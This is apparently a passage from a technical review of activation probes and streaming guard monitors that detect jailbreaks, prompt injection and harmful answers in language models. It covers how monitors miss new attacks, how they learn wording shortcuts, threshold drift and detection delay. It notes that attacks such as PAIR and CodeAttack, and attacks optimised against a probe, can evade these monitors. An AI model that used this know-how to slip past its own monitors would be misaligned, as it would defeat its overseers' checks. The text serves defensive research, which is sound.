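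A probe can also achieve a near-perfect score because the clean examples are easy to distinguish from the attacks. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when they had to distinguish each attack from a closely matched clean conversation. This drop occurred even though the probes' training data included the applications used in the evaluation.

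The main designs compare as follows:

| Study | What the probe predicts | What the training data leaves out | Result on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | Jailbreak success | One attack method | Mean accuracy of 41–64% in four models and 74–79% in Ministral |
| Luo and colleagues | Jailbreak success | One of five wrapper families | AUROC of 0.875 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Harmful request | All twelve attack families | Mean AUROC of 0.88–0.95, with 19–42% caught at 1% false positives |
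| Fomin | Malicious prompt | One of 18 datasets | AUROC 8.0–16.5 points below cross-validation |
| *Latent Undertow* | Harmful intent | One of 29 datasets | Best mean AUROC of 0.918 |
| *BASIS* | Presence of an injection | Five of six injection types | Perfect AUROC |

Probes do best at detecting attacks closely related to those they were trained on, and worst at predicting whether very different attacks will succeed. This pattern is plausible, but the studies also differ in their models, metrics and negative examples. A cleaner comparison would train one probe to detect harm and another to predict attack success, using the same activations, and test both on the same held-out attack families.

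### Adding a new attack to the data

To improve MTK's detection of SAA, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 600 stored examples from one harmful dataset with prompts in the style of SAA. In Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average detection rate for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. In Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same examples with ordinary harmful prompts had much smaller effects.

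These results come from a detector that measures how unusual a prompt's pattern of neighbours is, so a linear probe might respond differently. But a linear probe uses one set of weights for every attack, and changing them to catch one family of attacks can lower the scores of another. Developers who add a new family should retest the old ones.

Developers also need to know that a new attack has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed a monitor for this purpose. For each known attack $k$, it measures how far a prompt's activation $x$ lies from the centre of that attack's activations, and compares this distance $S_k(x)$ with the distances $R_{k,i}$ of $n_k$ known examples:

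$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:R_{k,i}\ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k+1}$$

A small $p_k(x)$ means that few examples of attack $k$ lie as far out as the new prompt. For each known attack, the monitor averages the evidence against a match over ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if every known attack remains a poor match for three steps in a row, so a switch from one known attack to another should not normally cause a lasting alarm.

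This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, where a source is an attack method applied to a particular model. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing detector, it intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. The method needs a stream of attack prompts, so it would not help with a single successful attempt by a new user. It also missed many new sources, perhaps because their activations resembled those of known attacks or because the evidence built up too slowly.

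### Reconciling poor transfer with shared steering vectors

Kirch and colleagues' probes transfer poorly, which seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that one attack's vector can stop other attacks. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports similar steering evidence for models that process images as well as text. Its defence uses a jailbreak direction from one dataset, and it worked almost as well with directions from two others. Attack success rates in LLaVA-1.5-7B differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

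However, the steering studies and the success probes use different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones, so their vectors include whatever all jailbreaks have in common. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and a change common to both groups cannot distinguish successes from failures.

A simple model makes this clear. Suppose attack $j$ shifts activations by $v_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all attacks and $u_j$ is specific to this one. Let $a_j$ be the share of successful attempts that use attack $j$, and $b_j$ its share of failed attempts. The attacks then contribute the following to the difference between the average success and the average failure:

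$$\sum_j a_jv_j-\sum_j b_jv_j=\sum_j(a_j-b_j)(c+u_j)=\sum_j(a_j-b_j)u_j$$

The common part $c$ cancels because the attacks' shares of successes add up to 1, as do their shares of failures. If attack A accounts for 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and attack B for the reverse, the remaining direction is $0.6u_A-0.6u_B$. It distinguishes A from B but may not help detect a third attack. Subtracting $v_A$ could still stop that third attack, because $v_A$ contains $c$.

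The calculation is exact for difference-in-means probes but only approximate for the probes Kirch and colleagues trained. It also assumes that an attack shifts activations equally whether it succeeds or fails. If successful attempts moved activations further along $c$, a probe could learn this difference and might transfer to attacks it was not trained on. Luo and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference. In all five of their wrapper families, successful attacks had lower average harmfulness scores than failed ones.

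Both results would also make sense if steering reversed a late effect that the attacks share, while the success probes relied on earlier disruptions that differ between attacks. The attacks may instead share a signal for success whose typical level varies between them, so that a fixed threshold fails even though the probe's ranking of prompts transfers. Kirch and colleagues' interpretation, that the mechanisms are distinct, could still be right if Ball and colleagues' vectors mainly make the model more likely to refuse in general.

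Different attacks seem to have something in common, but their success probably doesn't depend on one easily readable feature reaching the same level under every attack. If it did, Kirch and colleagues' probes should have transferred much better. Ball and colleagues' vectors worked better than random ones, which would be unexpected if attacks had nothing in common, even in how their effects can be reversed.

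A better test of distinct mechanisms would balance successes and failures within each attack, not just across the whole dataset. Then $a_j$ would equal $b_j$ for every attack, and information about the attack type would not help a probe separate successes from failures. If a probe trained on enough of this data still had an AUROC near or below 0.5 on new attacks, differences in mechanism would be a much more likely explanation.

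## When a probe reads wording or topic instead of harm

A probe can miss a new jailbreak even when the jailbreak affects the model in a familiar way. The probe may have learned a cue that merely accompanied harm in its training data, such as a violent word, a topic or a style of phrasing. It then misses harmful requests that lack the cue and flags harmless ones that have it.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation tracks harm and another tracks whether the prompt is a question. All the harmful training prompts are questions, at $(1,2)$, and all the harmless ones are instructions, at $(0,0)$. A difference-in-means probe uses the direction $w=(1,2)$, so harmful prompts score 5, harmless ones score 0, and a threshold of 2.5 separates them. But the probe misses a harmful instruction at $(1,0)$, which scores 1, and flags a harmless question at $(0,2)$, which scores 4.

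### Accurate probes that fail on other collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts largely detect cues of this kind. They trained probes on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using up to 500 prompts from each of several public collections. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections but much less accurate on other collections. One probe for Gemma-3-27B, trained on harmful prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions collection, detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

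On familiar data, a Naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences (n-grams) did nearly as well as the probes. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words into meanings, were also 94–98% accurate. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the wording.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by using a language model to replace the dangerous terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, which produced requests such as "make a bread". In Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell from 99% on familiar data to 23–30% on these harmless prompts, so the probes wrongly flagged at least 70% of them as malicious. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network all failed this way, so the main cause was not that the probes were linear.

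Wang and colleagues then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their instructional phrasing but not their meaning. Accuracy recovered to 82.7% for the support vector machine and 90.2% for the neural network, which suggests that the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

Individual words also affected the probes. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, most with alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and 200 harmful prompts with similar words. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless ones.

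Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure but did not specify which results the errors affected. They posted a revised version in December and published the study at a conference in July 2026 with the same conclusions. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution.

### How much mismatched formats explain

The collections differ in format as well as harm. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval, another harmful collection, consist mostly of questions, while HarmBench, AdvBench and the harmless collection Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained to separate BeaverTailsEval from Alpaca can do well just by detecting questions, and would then tend to mistake AdvBench's harmful instructions for harmless ones. Wang and colleagues trained probes on that pair. Their middle-layer probes were at least 99.6% accurate on data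 like their training data but detected only 32–46% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

Mismatched formats could also explain much of the rest. Replacing the dangerous terms keeps the format of the malicious collection, while paraphrasing changes it. Some XSTest prompts may also have been flagged partly because they are questions.

Wang and colleagues found that probes learned superficial patterns with every classifier and layer they tried, and they conclude that this is inherent to probing. Varying the classifier and layer cannot test that conclusion if the harmful and harmless training prompts differ in format each time. A fairer test would train a probe on harmful and harmless prompts with the same format.

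The failures on new collections are also hard to interpret from accuracy alone. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is a detection rate at one threshold. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99.6% accuracy on familiar data implies a false positive rate of at most 0.8% on Alpaca. A probe could detect only a third of AdvBench at such a strict threshold and still have a fairly good AUROC. The harmless rewrites are stronger evidence, because the probes flagged them even though they contained nothing harmful.

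Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models were right on at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and 99.8% of prompts from two harmless collections. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the test did not include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, so a model that relied on alarming words could also have done well.

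Fomin's work on held-out datasets suggests that the problem goes beyond this choice of collections. Six of his datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But accuracy at predicting the label also dropped by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five held-out datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Giving the classes equal weight in training did not eliminate the drop, and neither did several other standard remedies.

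*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result, in which removing the most predictive words from the prompts reduced probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on wording, but an AUROC so far below 0.5 means the removal must have reversed some cue as well as deleting others.

Models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection can have the same problem as probes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that these models often react to text that looks like an attack, whatever its intent.

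### Crossing harm with alarming wording

An experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* provides evidence on the other side. It varies harm and alarming wording separately in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a list of trigger words fixed before the results were known. There were four groups of 120 prompts:

| Prompts | Source | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
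| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless but alarming | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless and ordinary | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

The harm probe gave harmful prompts nearly the same score with or without trigger words, and gave alarming but harmless prompts much lower scores. Refusal was also more strongly associated with harm than with alarming wording, with coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20 in a logistic regression that included both.

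The model refused every harmful prompt, so trigger words could not have raised its refusal rate. A repeat on SmolLM2-1.7B avoided this ceiling because that model refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Harm therefore affected refusal much more than wording did.

The two harmless groups come from different datasets, so the difference between them may reflect style as well as alarming words. The 2.20 is best read as an upper limit on the effect of wording. The comparison between the two harmful groups avoids this problem because both groups come from AdvBench.

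However, the probe in that comparison learned from AdvBench and Alpaca, so it could have given both harmful groups high scores because it recognised AdvBench's style. Its much lower scores on unsafe prompts with different phrasing also suggest that it relied on style. In addition, the prompts without trigger words still contained other words that a word-counting classifier could learn to associate with harm, such as "insider trading" in one prompt.

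The experiment therefore shows that this probe did not depend on a short list of alarming words, but it does not show that the probe had learned to detect harm independently of phrasing. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mainly of instructions. Detecting questions would therefore help a probe less in separating those two datasets than in separating BeaverTailsEval from Alpaca.

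### What probes add to the text

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on better-matched data from XSTest, whose harmful prompts reuse the alarming words of its harmless ones. He divided the prompts into eight groups by type, such as words with two meanings or figurative language, and kept each harmless type together with its harmful counterpart. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The probe could not succeed by memorising the alarming words in the test group, because those words appeared with both labels.

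For comparison, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone, the best of which used sequences of three to five characters. He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Alarming harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
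| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 for every model and every held-out group. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm that simple word patterns do not capture, and that a linear probe can learn to use it. This result counts against the claim that probes inherently learn only superficial patterns.

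On OR-Bench, however, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it was within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm. Some of those apparent false alarms may be disagreements about labels, since OR-Bench uses its own moderation process to decide which prompts are harmless. The probes were also trained on only 450 prompts, so more varied data might improve them.

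### Topic detection and thresholds that do not carry over

A probe can also learn to detect topics. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. It measured how well each probe separated the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark from their 100 harmless counterparts, and how well each separated two collections of harmless prompts. A probe that responded only to harm should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on the two harmless collections.

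They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions and then applied it to other prompts:

| Measurement | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Harmful JailbreakBench prompts flagged | 89% | 21% |
| General instructions flagged | 1.8% | 1.3% |
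| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts flagged | 26% | 7% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | 15% | 1% |

The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better, but it also separated the harmless collections fairly well, so a high AUROC for harm does not rule out sensitivity to topic. The harmless pair is an imperfect control, since a probe could reasonably score one collection higher if its prompts sound more dangerous.

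The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts but flagged 26% of the harmless ones in JailbreakBench. A moderate shift in scores is enough to cause this. If the harmless scores in a collection follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false positive rate at threshold $\tau$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

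where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 1.8% puts the threshold 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of 26% puts it 0.64 above. If the spread stays the same, the average harmless score needs to rise by only about one and a half standard deviations.

A deployed monitor's false alarm rate depends on how much of its traffic resembles the harder prompts. Suppose 5% of harmless traffic resembles JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and the rest resembles the general instructions. The monitor would then flag about 3% of all harmless traffic, and 43% of the false alarms would come from that 5%. Many of the false alarms would affect people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as security researchers.

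A threshold chosen on one dataset can also be too strict for another. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench because those prompts received lower scores.

A probe's threshold may not carry over to a new version of a model either, even when its ranking of prompts does. Tsatsos applied his probes unchanged to models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base models on answers from its reasoning model R1. The fine-tuning had rotated the direction between harmless and harmful activations by 30–35 degrees, but AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. But the probes flagged 38–68% of alarming but harmless prompts, up from 29–42%. Developers therefore need to recalibrate a probe on current traffic after a model update, even if its AUROC looks unchanged.

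### Controls that separate a harm probe from a cue detector

Several controls give different results for the two kinds of probe:

| Control | Expected from a harm probe | Expected from a cue detector |
|---|---|---|
| Train a text-only classifier on the same prompts | The probe does clearly better | The two do about equally well |
| Test harmless prompts that share the wording of harmful ones | Low scores | High scores |
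| Test harmful prompts with unfamiliar wording | High scores | Low scores |
| Compare two harmless collections | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC far from 0.5 |
| Leave a whole collection out of training | A small drop in AUROC | A large drop in AUROC |

The text-only classifier needs to be strong. On XSTest, a classifier using only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.508 and one using single words had 0.679, so comparing the probes with either would have made them look better than comparing them with the character-based classifier did. The comparison should also cover more than one dataset, since the probes' advantage on XSTest mostly disappeared on OR-Bench for Llama.

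Fomin offers a way to find out which features a probe depends on. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features from a large set. He trained a probe on those features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

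A retention value near 1 means no single dataset accounts for the feature's weight. If the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, retention is 0.125, and the feature probably reflects something peculiar to that dataset. Fomin classified 28–44% of the most important features as shortcuts of this kind. High retention does not prove that a feature represents harm, because many datasets can share a cue such as violent vocabulary.

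Control data can also be used to train probes. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training them on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary. In a small pilot study, this substantially improved performance on other such pairs. Prompts that share vocabulary can still differ in topic or sentence structure, so developers would need to match those as well.

Another approach adds a classification instruction after the user's message and reads the activations there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that this made probes transfer better to new data. The improvement remained when the added text contained no words related to attacks, so trigger words in the instruction did not cause it. However, the instruction itself has fixed wording, and the paper does not claim that the resulting probe measures true harmfulness.

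These controls mostly use plain prompts, and a probe that passes them can still fail under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe flagged 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the harmful prompts that an attack had optimised to evade it. The cause is unclear from this failure alone, because an attack could lower the probe's score by weakening the model's representation of harm or just by removing a cue that the probe relied on.

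When a probe fails on a jailbreak, training a new probe on matched harmful and harmless requests inside that jailbreak can show whether the information that distinguishes them is still there. If the new probe separates held-out requests at the same layer and token, the information is still there and the old probe was reading the wrong direction, which better training data could fix. If the new probe fails even with plenty of training data, the attack has probably removed the information or made it inaccessible to a linear probe, and the monitor would need to read a different layer, token or signal.

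## Detecting harm while the answer is being written

Jailbreaks work in different ways, but each succeeds only if the model writes something harmful. A probe that reads activations while the model answers might therefore catch attacks that a prompt probe misses. But it can't flag an attack until the model has begun to answer, and by then the user may already be reading.

### Whether different routes meet again in the answer

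Chua and colleagues built a second pair of harmfulness and refusal directions from answers instead of prompts. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals. The model normally refuses harmful prompts, so they obtained the harmful answers by removing its refusal direction. If $\mu_B$, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_R$ are the averages for harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals, the directions are

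$$v_{\text{harm}} = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\mu_R-\mu_H}{\lVert\mu_R-\mu_H\rVert}.$$

They then projected the answers from three successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B onto these directions. The persona attack (DAN) and the rewriting attack (PAIR) affect the prompt's activations differently, but their answers clustered together with ordinary harmful answers. Answers to the code attack (CodeAttack) were also separate from harmless ones, but they formed their own region with weaker signals. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

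So two of the three routes converged again in the answer, and the third converged only partly. These results describe the positions of groups, not detection rates. Chua and colleagues also measured each group at the token where its signal peaked. A monitor has no information about which attack is being used, so it would have to use either a token chosen in advance or the highest score so far. Using the highest score also raises the scores of harmless answers.

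The response-side harmfulness direction may also respond to harmful requests that the model refuses. Its cosine similarity with the response-side refusal direction was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. Since both are positive, it follows from the definitions that

$$(\mu_H-\mu_B)^{\top}\mu_R > (\mu_H-\mu_B)^{\top}\mu_H.$$

The average refusal therefore scores higher on this "harmfulness" direction than the average harmful answer. One likely reason is that both kinds of response follow harmful prompts, which their tokens can attend to. A monitor that used this direction unchanged would tend to flag safe refusals. Developers can counter this by labeling refusals as harmless in the monitor's training data.

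### Reading the prompt, the answer or both

For Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements suggest the following harmfulness signals:

| Input | Signal in the prompt | Signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request that the model answers | High | High |
| Persona attack | High | High |
| Rewriting attack | Below harmless prompts | High |
| Code attack | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

A harmfulness probe that reads only the answer could catch the rewriting attack, which a prompt probe misses. It might also catch the code attack if its threshold were low enough. Using both probes would let the system stop the persona attack before the answer begins and still catch the rewriting attack later, but each probe would need a higher threshold to keep the total false positive rate the same.

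A probe that monitors answers needs its own training data and threshold, because a probe trained on prompts may not work on answers. In Qwen, the harmfulness directions from prompts and answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27.

### Changing the model instead of monitoring it

Chua and colleagues used their measurements to change the model, not to monitor it. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes the model so that harmful inputs activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the two prompt-side directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

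$$L = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m=0.5$. A persona prompt with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The same losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original.

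The average attack success score across four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama (4.67-fold) and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen (4.75-fold). These scores are a judge's 1–5 ratings rescaled to 0–1, not the share of attempts that succeeded. CodeAttack's score fell much less, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen.

Much of the improvement came from the two further terms. In a comparison on three of the attacks, those terms alone lowered Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling losses lowered it to 0.120. Coupling the directions only in the prompt also gave 0.120. In Qwen, prompt-only coupling did slightly better than coupling in both places, at 0.147 against 0.173. The main benefit of coupling in both places was that the models refused fewer harmless prompts.

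HARC does not flag attacks, so these results do not show how well a probe would detect them. A monitor flags suspicious answers without changing the model's behaviour, so developers can decide what to do about them. Developers could use both HARC and a monitor, but fine-tuning shifts the activations, so they would need to refit the probe afterwards. Someone with access to the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples, and Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it.

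### A monitor inside a research agent

A deep research agent uses a language model in separate stages to plan a search, read web pages and write a report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a harmfulness probe to each stage of one such agent, WebThinker, running on the model QwQ-32B. Scores were roughly neutral for retrieved web content and close to the decision boundary for the research assistant. Only the report-writing stage scored consistently on the harmful side.

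They then used the probe as a monitor. At the end of each stage, the probe scores a final-layer activation, with the stage's prompt and output as context. The system flags the stage if the score exceeds 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. After six flags, it stops, discards the draft and returns a refusal. This cut attack success, as scored by a language model, from 42% to 5% on the StrongREJECT benchmark and from 35% to 4% on JailbreakBench.

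The paper doesn't report the rate of harmless projects stopped, and a monitor that stopped every project would have cut both figures to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may cause unnecessary refusals. Requiring six flags should reduce them. Suppose a harmless project has 20 stages and the probe wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, the project has an 88% chance of at least one flag but only about a 1% chance of at least six. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. For example, a legitimate report on poisons could trigger a flag at almost every stage.

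### What the user sees before an alarm

The research agent delivers its report at the end, so the monitor can discard a harmful draft before anyone reads it. A chat assistant usually shows each token as the model produces it. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting choice between holding the answer back until a check finishes and accepting a period in which the user may see harmful text.

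A buffer is a compromise between the two. If harm begins at token $a$, the alarm comes at token $b$, and the interface always holds back the latest $B$ tokens, the number of harmful tokens shown is

$$\max(0,\; b-a-B).$$

If harmful text begins at token 40 and the monitor flags it at token 52, a user who sees each token immediately will have seen 12 harmful tokens. A buffer that holds back the latest 20 tokens would prevent this. At 50 tokens per second, that buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds, while holding back a whole 500-token answer would delay it by 10 seconds.

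*ADTGuard* (2026) describes a late alarm. The model was writing suggestions for ridiculing someone in kind-sounding language. The monitor stopped the answer at token 105 of 236, which blocked six suggestions, but the user had already seen four.

The delay also depends on how often the monitor runs. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a monitor that can score every tenth token to save computing time, which can delay detection by up to nine tokens. Some monitors wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks text as it appears, requires two suspicious tokens in a row. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) average their scores over consecutive tokens, so that one stray high score doesn't block the rest of an answer.

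False alarms add up over the tokens of an answer, just as they do over the messages of a conversation, so developers need to set a monitor's threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole answers.

A monitor can also flag an answer before the harmful text appears. Kavumba and colleagues trained a guard model to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For each partial answer in the training data, they sampled 16 continuations from four language models, had another model score each one for harm, and used the average score as the target. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75.

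Of 813 unsafe answers, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. A flag can count as on time even when most of the harmful sentence is already on the screen. *AERIC* (2026) applies the same idea to activations, on the grounds that they contain information about upcoming text that the text so far does not fully reveal.

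### How streaming probes compare with guard models

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three monitors on the same 813 unsafe answers, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. SingProbe is a probe that reads three of the model's layers. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model. ToRA, their own design, reuses the monitored model's weights and adds small trained components in its upper layers. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of a set of safe answers.

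| Monitor | Detected at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Detected at 1% | Median delay at 1% | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 85.9% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens | 3.5% |

SingProbe used the least compute but missed more than half of the unsafe answers at the stricter threshold. The delays cover only the answers that a monitor caught. With a 12-token buffer, SingProbe would have hidden all the harmful text in about half of the answers it caught, or roughly a quarter of all the unsafe answers.

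The probe's disadvantage may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. On a different collection of safe answers, with thresholds meant to flag 5%, SingProbe flagged 4.8%, Qwen3Guard-Stream 8.6% and ToRA 8.3%. SingProbe is more complex than a single-direction probe because it combines its three layers through a small attention module, so these figures don't show how well one direction would do.

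The threshold matters at least as much as the choice of monitor. In Kavumba and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 9.6% of these 813 answers at its default setting. In Zibakhsh and colleagues' comparison, the same guard missed 39% when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of safe answers.

Detection during the answer also depends heavily on the training labels. When Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA only on labels for complete prompts and answers, it detected 19.9% of unsafe answers at the 5% threshold. Adding labels at 128 points within each answer raised this to 83.5%, although its accuracy on complete answers barely changed. A probe that classifies finished answers well may therefore be a poor streaming monitor. In a pilot run without labels for where the harm began, ToRA detected 85.0% of unsafe answers, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5.

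### Why early detection can be misleading

Of 813 unsafe answers in the usual test sets, 91% were already unsafe in the first sentence. A monitor that reacted only to the harmful request would therefore look fast and accurate on these tests. The same problem affects PGuard's result that 86.3% of the unsafe answers it detected triggered an alarm within the first tenth of their length. That figure also leaves out the unsafe answers PGuard missed and doesn't measure the delay from the point where the harm began.

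The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, introduces a benchmark designed to avoid this problem. SingStreamBench contains 210 manually checked examples, including safe refusals of harmful requests, safe openings that continue safely, and long safe openings that turn harmful. Across this benchmark, a larger version of it, and one other test set, SingProbe had an average AUROC of 0.948 for separating harmful tokens from harmless ones, compared with 0.899 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

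In Zibakhsh and colleagues' own test on SingStreamBench, SingProbe also did better than both other monitors, the reverse of the ranking in the table. They point out that the same language model marked where harm begins in this benchmark and labelled SingProbe's training data. SingProbe may therefore have an advantage because it learned the judgements that the benchmark uses.

The exact point where harm starts in an answer is often unclear. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a set of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every token. The SingProbe paper reports many errors in these labels, partly because whether a word is harmful depends on the words around it. A lead of two or three tokens is therefore weak evidence that one monitor detects harm faster than another.

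Even with perfect labels, a monitor can't avoid some delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a hallucination as a change in a stream of data, where allowing fewer false alarms generally means detecting the change later. It estimates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. The minimum for harmful content could be different.

### Reasoning and tool calls

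Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the interface hides the reasoning, an alarm raised during it can stop a harmful answer before the user sees any of it. *SentGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that checks both reasoning and answers one sentence at a time. The guard detected 89.75% of unsafe cases by the second sentence and 99.81% by the sixth. Its false positive rate averaged 7.41% across five benchmarks, which is high for a monitor that blocks users directly.

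Harm may be harder for probes to detect in a model's reasoning than in its responses. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SingProbe scored 74.3 on reasoning and averaged 77.6 across eight tests of responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.7 on reasoning. A model can describe a harmful method in its reasoning while deciding to refuse, so a monitor trained only on answers could raise unnecessary alarms.

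The monitor has to judge a tool call before the call runs, because a buffer can hold back text but can't undo a sent email or a deleted file. Chen and colleagues' monitor waits for six flags, which would let an agent complete five suspicious stages first. That may be acceptable when the agent only reads web pages, but not when a single stage can cause harm.

Pausing before each tool call should add little delay. The guard models that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That was up to 97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed to produce one token, but it would be negligible compared with the time most web searches take.

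## Reading several layers and several signals

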